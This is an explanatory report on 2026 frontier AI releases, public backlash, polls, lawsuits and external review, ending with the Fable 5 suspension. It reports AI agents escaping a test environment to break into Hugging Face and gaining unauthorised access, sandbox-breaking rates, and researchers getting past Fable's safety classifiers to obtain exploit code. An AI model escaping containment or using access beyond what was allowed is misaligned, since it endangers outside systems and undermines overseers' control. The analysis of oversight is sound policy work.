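# Frontier AI releases, public backlash and external review before release

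## Releases, reviewers and the question at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, known in the field as labs, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The models write software, work through long tasks with little supervision, help with biology research and find security holes in other people's programs. Most of these skills are useful to attackers as well as defenders, so when a lab releases a new model, it affects people who had no say in the release.

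Some critics argue that a lab that keeps releasing more capable models without an outside check will face a backlash from the public, legislators and governments, and should therefore seek external review first. External review means any examination of a model, or of the lab's case for its safety, by people outside the lab. Backlash means organised or damaging opposition that aims to stop, punish or reverse what the lab did, so a bad opinion poll alone does not count. The argument is hard to assess, partly because people use "release" and "unchecked" to mean several different things.

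### What counts as a release

Staff inside a lab use a model well before any customer does, a stage called internal deployment. At Anthropic in 2026, this use was extensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff were working with unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October. Users of the most capable one estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it suggests that the models had become part of daily work. Outsiders seldom see this stage, but for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February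 to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally.

In a limited preview, the lab gives access only to outside users it has picked. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a DeepLearning.AI news article from May, 50 organisations were using it to find and patch flaws in their software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve everyone.

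General release makes a model available to any customer through an app, an interface for programmers or downloadable weights. With an app or an interface, the model stays on servers that the lab controls, so the lab can watch for misuse, withdraw the model or change its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests or acting outside its authorised task. The lab's control of the servers made it possible to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

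A single model can also be in general and restricted release at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology; organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. If Fable blocks a request, a different Anthropic model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. The claim that a model "passed review" is therefore ambiguous, because a reviewer may have tested it with or without the filters that ordinary customers encounter, and the results can differ.

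A lab cannot recall a model once it has released the weights for download. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy published weights, run the model on their own machines and remove the safeguards. Open weights do make outside testing easier. METR's *Featured Research* page lists evaluations, done with "no company involvement", of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which Chinese companies published as open weights. But such testing comes after the release, when a bad result can warn people and cannot undo the release.

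### Who decides

The lab that trained a model usually decides whether to release it, under a safety framework that the lab wrote. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which capabilities the company would regard as dangerous, how it will look for them and what protections it will apply if it finds them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, many leading companies committed to publishing one. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomes the frameworks but objects that the companies largely decided for themselves what counts as dangerous. It points out that food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of their own products.

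Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example. The company calls version 3.4, which took effect in July, a "voluntary framework". It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Every three to six months Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

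The policy ties external review to Anthropic's periodic risk reports. These do not come out with each new model, so no particular release is conditional on review. The policy requires a full review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is past the threshold for automated research.

That threshold also leaves much room for judgement. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. METR's estimate for Anthropic, as reported by The Indian Express, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, careful readers could disagree about whether the rate has doubled, and under the policy Anthropic's reading prevails. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the release, Mowshowitz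 (2026) accepted most of Anthropic's risk conclusions about the new model, but he cited the METR estimate and rejected the company's decision that one of its autonomy thresholds remained uncrossed.

The public learns about such decisions mainly from the system card, where a lab reports a model's test results and its reasons for releasing it. The card for Mythos 5.2 covers many topics, including biology, cybersecurity, resistance to manipulation and attempts to escape from test environments. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside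 Anthropic could tell what score would have changed that conclusion.

Legislators have so far left most of this arrangement in place. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the claims. In autumn 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that no law required third-party evaluation, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. In September, six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

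The lab also decides whether to hold a model back. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said no incident had forced the pause. In the same essay he proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators would be able to block a commercial release, and even training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

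### Who the reviewers are

The field is small. One estimate in NPR's report puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and a handful of names recur:

- METR, the non-profit already mentioned, studies how much models can do on their own and how far they speed up AI research.
- Apollo Research looks for signs that a model could covertly work against its developers.
- Transluce, a non-profit, is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
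- SecureBio, also a non-profit, measures what models can do in biology.

Commercial firms have entered external review more recently. Accenture, a consulting company, is supplying Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a lab for a period with access to its systems and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

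Governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, oversees an interagency group that tests models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to submit models before release, again voluntarily. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design.

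### What "unchecked" can mean

The leading labs test their models before release, so their releases are not unchecked in the literal sense. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, to see whether it would break out. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic published the higher figures for the earlier models too, which suggests that it did not want only reassuring numbers.

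More often, critics complain that nobody outside the company tested the model. Companies do keep much of the testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. Models deployed internally also get far less outside attention than models on sale. But outsiders have tested several flagship releases, so anyone who calls those releases unchecked must mean something other than a lack of outside testing.

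They can fairly mean that the testers had no power over the decision. A lab can receive a worrying report and still release the model. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often outside findings lead to action. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

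The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, because Casper and his co-authors counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and credited the finding. They would have counted a quiet fix as no response. Even so, if the public cannot see whether a warning changed anything, it has little reason to treat the warning system as a check on companies.

The remedy depends on which problem the critics want solved. A lab can fix a lack of outside testing by inviting testers in, as some labs have begun to do. But if the problem is that testers cannot stop a release, the remedy has to be a binding promise by the lab or a law of the kind Amodei now proposes.

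### Two questions

The critics argue that releases of powerful models provoke backlash and that labs should seek external review before release. The first claim can be tested against polls, lawsuits, bills and government orders. Whether labs should follow the advice depends on what review can find, what it costs and who carries it out.

Whether frontier AI releases provoke a public backlash is a separate question from whether external review before release is worthwhile. Releases might provoke a great deal of anger that no reviewer could reduce, for instance if people mainly feared for their jobs. The public might also ignore releases entirely, and review could still be worth having because labs make mistakes about their own models.

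For example, in a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about model use, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither finding depends on public or political attention. A company that uses its risk reports to decide what to build and deploy has reason to want such errors found, especially before it decides. Both reviews came months after the reports they examined.

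## Does releasing powerful models provoke backlash?

The case for seeking external review in order to avoid a backlash rests on five premises:

1. Fast releases expose people to risk or disruption that they did not agree to.
2. People blame the labs.
3. Blame turns into costly action.
4. That action is worse than a slower release would have been.
5. External review makes such action less likely.

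The events of 2026 provide evidence mainly on exposure, blame and action. They also raise doubt about whether release itself provokes backlash, because several of the harshest responses concerned models that no customer had used.

### Exposure without consent

When a lab releases a model that is good at finding security holes, a hospital with outdated software is in more danger, whatever the hospital thinks of AI. A quick release also leaves the hospital less time to repair its software. Models can similarly disrupt people's work, since an employer can buy one and reorganise a job without asking the person who does it.

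Few Americans believe that AI development is led by organisations that represent their interests. In a Quinnipiac University poll that The Decoder reported in *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5% of respondents said it was and 47% said it was not. The question does not measure consent directly, but the answers fit poorly with the idea that people have accepted the risks of AI by using it.

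The premise is too narrow, though, because people can be at risk without any release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the models involved, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to that risk either. A lab could delay a release for months and still endanger outsiders.

### What people think of the pace, and whom they blame

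Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI was moving too quickly (TechRadar, *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*).

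These polls asked about AI development, and a respondent who answered "too fast" may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork. Many of the same people also want the US to keep up. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found that most thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it altogether, which very few wanted, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A lab that delayed a model would satisfy these respondents' wish for slower development but might make them worry about falling behind China.

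Opinion of AI has worsened while use has grown. In a Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, reported in Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. The disapproval may be shallow, since people who feared a product would avoid it. Or people may use chatbots at work because their colleagues do and still want the government to restrain the companies that make them. Young people fit the second explanation better. The Decoder reports that Generation Z is the age group most familiar with AI tools, and that 81% of its members expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

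A poll by Bentley University and Gallup also found that attitudes toward AI had worsened. Nearly four in ten US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. That share is lower than Quinnipiac's, probably because the questions differ. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, when labs also kept releasing stronger models, so a steady run of releases does not by itself turn people against AI.

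Only 27% of the Bentley-Gallup respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" covers every firm that uses AI, so the figure doesn't show whether people blame the labs in particular. The best figures on individual companies come from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release about a survey of 1,566 registered voters from 2 to 4 May. When asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came top with 10%. Voters viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively by margins of 20 to 42 points, and viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points.

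Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it has an interest in finding that they have a problem. Its figures also don't clearly show that releasing powerful models provokes backlash. Google releases frontier models and voters like it, presumably because they know it for search. Meta and X had angered people through social media long before they had competitive AI models. Low trust is also common across American institutions. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup, reports that average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years running.

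Americans blame the government as well as the AI labs. In a mid-May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News and YouGov, two-thirds doubted that US policy would ensure AI was used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Large majorities also thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

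### From blame to action

A bad rating does a lab little harm until somebody acts on it. The rise in use suggests that customers have not cancelled their subscriptions in large numbers. Local residents have been more active, mainly in opposing data centres. A third of the voters in the Veleonis survey would oppose a data centre near them regardless of the details, and half named electricity, water or other environmental impacts as a concern.

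Some of the protest has come from inside the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, said in September that he was resigning because the two companies put beating competitors ahead of safety. Lawmakers appeared to be responding to him when they questioned OpenAI that week, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Employees of both companies have also told Axios that they fear unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

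Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September. He sent the company 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, called its handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Much of his evidence came from outside reviewers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR then published an assessment of the incident in August. Hawley cited their findings but objected that they had been unable to query the model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity (MeriTalk, 2026, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*). Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked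 OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies that broke the law could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill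 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, does not share the labs' view of the danger and has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, as Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026).

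State governments have mostly gone to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or many people. He alleges that the company made misleading statements about safety, and that its models reached non-public data on Australian government websites and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

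Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

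Four days before California's suit, a group of non-profits including Public Citizen asked another San Francisco judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida is thus seeking external review of development as well as release.

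Blame has clearly led to action, but most of the consequences for AI companies are still to come. OpenAI has to pay lawyers and produce documents, and its executives may have to testify. The larger threats depend on judges and legislators who have not yet decided. Those threats became more serious in November, when Democrats who want to regulate AI won back control of Congress, as Boston 25 News noted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

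### What set the actions off

If releases were the main cause of the backlash, most of these actions should concern models that labs had released, and some do. Announcing Florida's June lawsuit, state attorney general James Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had "knowingly released and aggressively marketed" ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, claiming that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The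 US government's order against Claude Fable 5 also concerned a model on general release.

The ChatGPT cases only partly fit the premise that releasing powerful models provokes backlash. They concern the everyday behaviour of a mass-market product that has been on sale for years, and none of them depends on a jump in capability or on how quickly one model followed another. A reviewer who tested a new model's hacking skills before launch could have approved it without finding any of the problems these states complain about.

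Most of the autumn's actions stemmed from testing. Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hawley and Van Hollen both cited the Hugging Face attack. Sanders's office cited escapes and unauthorised access by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify the proposed ban. A bipartisan group of ten House members gave similar reasons when they urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

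Officials do not always distinguish between testing a model and releasing it. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI about the July incident and said the company had "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Labs would consider the word wrong because the model was still being tested, but it makes sense from the point of view of a company whose servers the agents entered. If voters see it the same way, a lab will get little credit for keeping a dangerous model off the market.

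It is harder to tell whether the FTC inquiry is an example of such backlash. Walker reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have started it, although the FTC did ask about security incidents in its later subpoenas.

The labs' own warnings have also contributed to the backlash. The non-profits' complaint quotes Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on the possibility of AI destroying civilisation. In his letter to OpenAI, Hawley mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A lab that believes its own warnings faces an awkward choice, because being candid about the danger gives opponents evidence, while staying silent would support the charge that it misled the public.

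Job fears and data centres matter more in the polls than in the lawsuits. In the September CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. Quinnipiac measured a rise in negative opinion in March, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain it. It seems likely that worries about work and living costs had already made the public more negative about AI, and that the incidents then gave officials a specific wrong to investigate. Political ambition probably contributed too, since possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing out AI proposals in September.

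A release can still change minds. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* reports that some well-known sceptics began to take the dangers of AI more seriously after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023 and users published exchanges in which it behaved aggressively. The post gives two commentators as examples rather than a systematic review. Releases can also reduce concern. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many observers in August 2025, some took it as a sign that progress was slowing.

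The evidence therefore supports a broader premise than the original, that developing powerful models quickly and with weak control provokes backlash. Bonta makes a similar claim when he blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. Pressure to release may well cause such a culture, but a review that began just before launch would come after much of the risky testing.

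### Two precedents

Genetically modified crops are a common example of a technology that companies introduced faster than the public would accept. Shipments of Monsanto's modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the same year the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans. Campaigners and shoppers objected to the soybeans, and British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand food. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. Monsanto and its competitors lost years of sales in a large market, and people who expect a backlash against AI predict similar losses for its developers.

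But European regulators had assessed and approved the soybeans before they arrived, so outside review did not prevent the opposition. Americans ate the same crops with much less protest, which suggests that Europeans' loss of trust in food regulators mattered at least as much as the product. Shoppers also gained nothing obvious from modified soy and could easily do without it. Many people who distrust AI use it every week, which makes a consumer revolt like Europe's less likely.

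The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was much faster. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Waymo, which also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, kept its permits.

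In both the Cruise and OpenAI cases, officials objected to the incident and to what the company told them about it. The difference in treatment between Cruise and Waymo suggests that a company's conduct after an accident can matter more than the presence of its technology. But Cruise needed a permit, which an agency could withdraw within weeks. American labs need no such permit to train or release a model, so state officials who want to stop one have to persuade a judge. Like the soybeans, Cruise's cars had official approval before the trouble began.

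### When backlash is warranted

Many of the people behind the backlash see it as democracy at work, though we have so far treated it as something a sensible company would want to avoid. Sanders said that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" in a press release that the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If a lab puts outsiders in danger without asking them, lawsuits and Senate inquiries are among the few ways they can respond. A lab that sought external review mainly to prevent such responses would be trying to escape control by the people it affects.

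As this objection shows, the premise that backlash is worse than a slower release does not specify for whom it is worse. If OpenAI had to give up profits, its shareholders would lose, but the public would have good reason to approve if the company had earned those profits through tests that endangered other people's computer systems.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues a more calculating version of the same idea, that reckless deployments frighten people and a frightened public may come to take the risks of AI seriously while there is still time to act. But its author also worries that the subject could become partisan, as climate change did in the US, where many people grew more sceptical as the scientific evidence accumulated. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll lends some support to that worry, though majorities of both parties said AI was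 developing too quickly.

Opponents can be right to be angry and still choose a poor remedy. OpenAI has a fair point that California sued one company over a problem that several share. The non-profits want five companies to stop developing new models, which would also deprive people of safe and useful models. Whether a response is warranted depends on what the lab did and how well the remedy fits, and officials often lack the information to judge. Bonta's office, for example, complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents.

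External review could help here even if it did not reduce the number of lawsuits. Reviewers with good access could tell officials which incidents were serious, giving them some basis for treating a lab leniently or harshly. Such findings might well increase the pressure on a lab, as METR's assessment did when Hawley used it against OpenAI. Pressure can also lead to more review. In the week of California's lawsuit, OpenAI announced that it would give four outside organisations "deep access" to its internal models and systems. It linked the plan to its commitments under the White House agreement of September, but ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced the decision.

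## The 2026 test case: the Fable 5 suspension and the GPT-5.6 preview

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, even though Anthropic had put the model through weeks of outside testing. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. These two cases are a rare chance to see whether external review protects a lab from a hostile reaction.

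### The May draft and the June order

In early May, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to require government review of models before release. They cited Anthropic's Mythos model as the catalyst, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A day later CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their existing agreements.

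CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusal. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings but gave the centre no power to block a release.

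More than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, three days after that report, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) wrote that David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump said he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' later article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

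Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much had changed. BGR called it "scaled-back", while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the May draft as "nearly identical". The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, put the review window at 90 days in the original and 30 in the final version. If that is right, BGR's description is fairer, because labs release new models every few weeks or months, so a window two months shorter is a large change.

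The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. General release may come later. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify because of other dangers, such as its skill in biology.

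The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this does not restrict the powers that agencies already had by law, which a later clause preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were two versions of a single model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos reserved for selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export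 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that a person close to the White House said Amazon had informed the government.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details (both accounts are in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

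### Why officials acted, and how Anthropic replied

Officials said they had tried persuasion first. They checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, urged Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

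Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the directive gave no specific details of the concern. It said it had reviewed what it believed to be the underlying report and found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also discover. It later tested several of those models, and all of them reproduced the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

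Anthropic's argument depends on how Fable's safety classifiers work. These smaller AI systems monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets past them is likely to reach something harmless. Anthropic believes the Amazon researchers reached only harmless material that the classifiers block as a precaution.

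Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things is specific enough for an outside security team to check. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP. But the tests do not fully answer the officials' worry. Fable had Mythos's abilities behind a filter, and if a simple technique got past the edge of that filter, an official could reasonably ask what a better technique would reach. Anthropic thought that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much risk to accept from flaws that nobody had found yet, and testing other models on the known flaw could not settle that.

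Semafor linked the controls to another concern, that China might get access to the model and copy it by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). That concern would explain why officials chose a rule about foreign nationals. It fits less well with how the dispute ended, because a filter for one jailbreak does little to keep a Chinese company from using Fable.

### The way back

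Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

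Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the two weeks had served to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. He did not explain what a model must do to be aligned in this sense, so his remark gave other labs little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

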